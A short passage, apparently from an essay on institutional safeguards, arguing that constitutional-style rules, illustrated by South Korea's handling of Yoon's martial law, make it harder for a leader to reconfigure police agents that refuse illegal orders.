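Few leaders start with that much control, and a rule can make it harder to acquire. South Korea's constitution gave everyone a clear test of whether Yoon's martial law was still valid, and most people accepted the result, even though the constitution could not physically stop his soldiers. Similarly, a president who wanted police agents to stop refusing illegal orders would have to replace the people who approve changes or openly defy them. Either step would warn legislators, officers and voters before the agents changed. A governing party also has a selfish reason to adopt such rules while it can, because its opponents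 may control the same agents after the next election.
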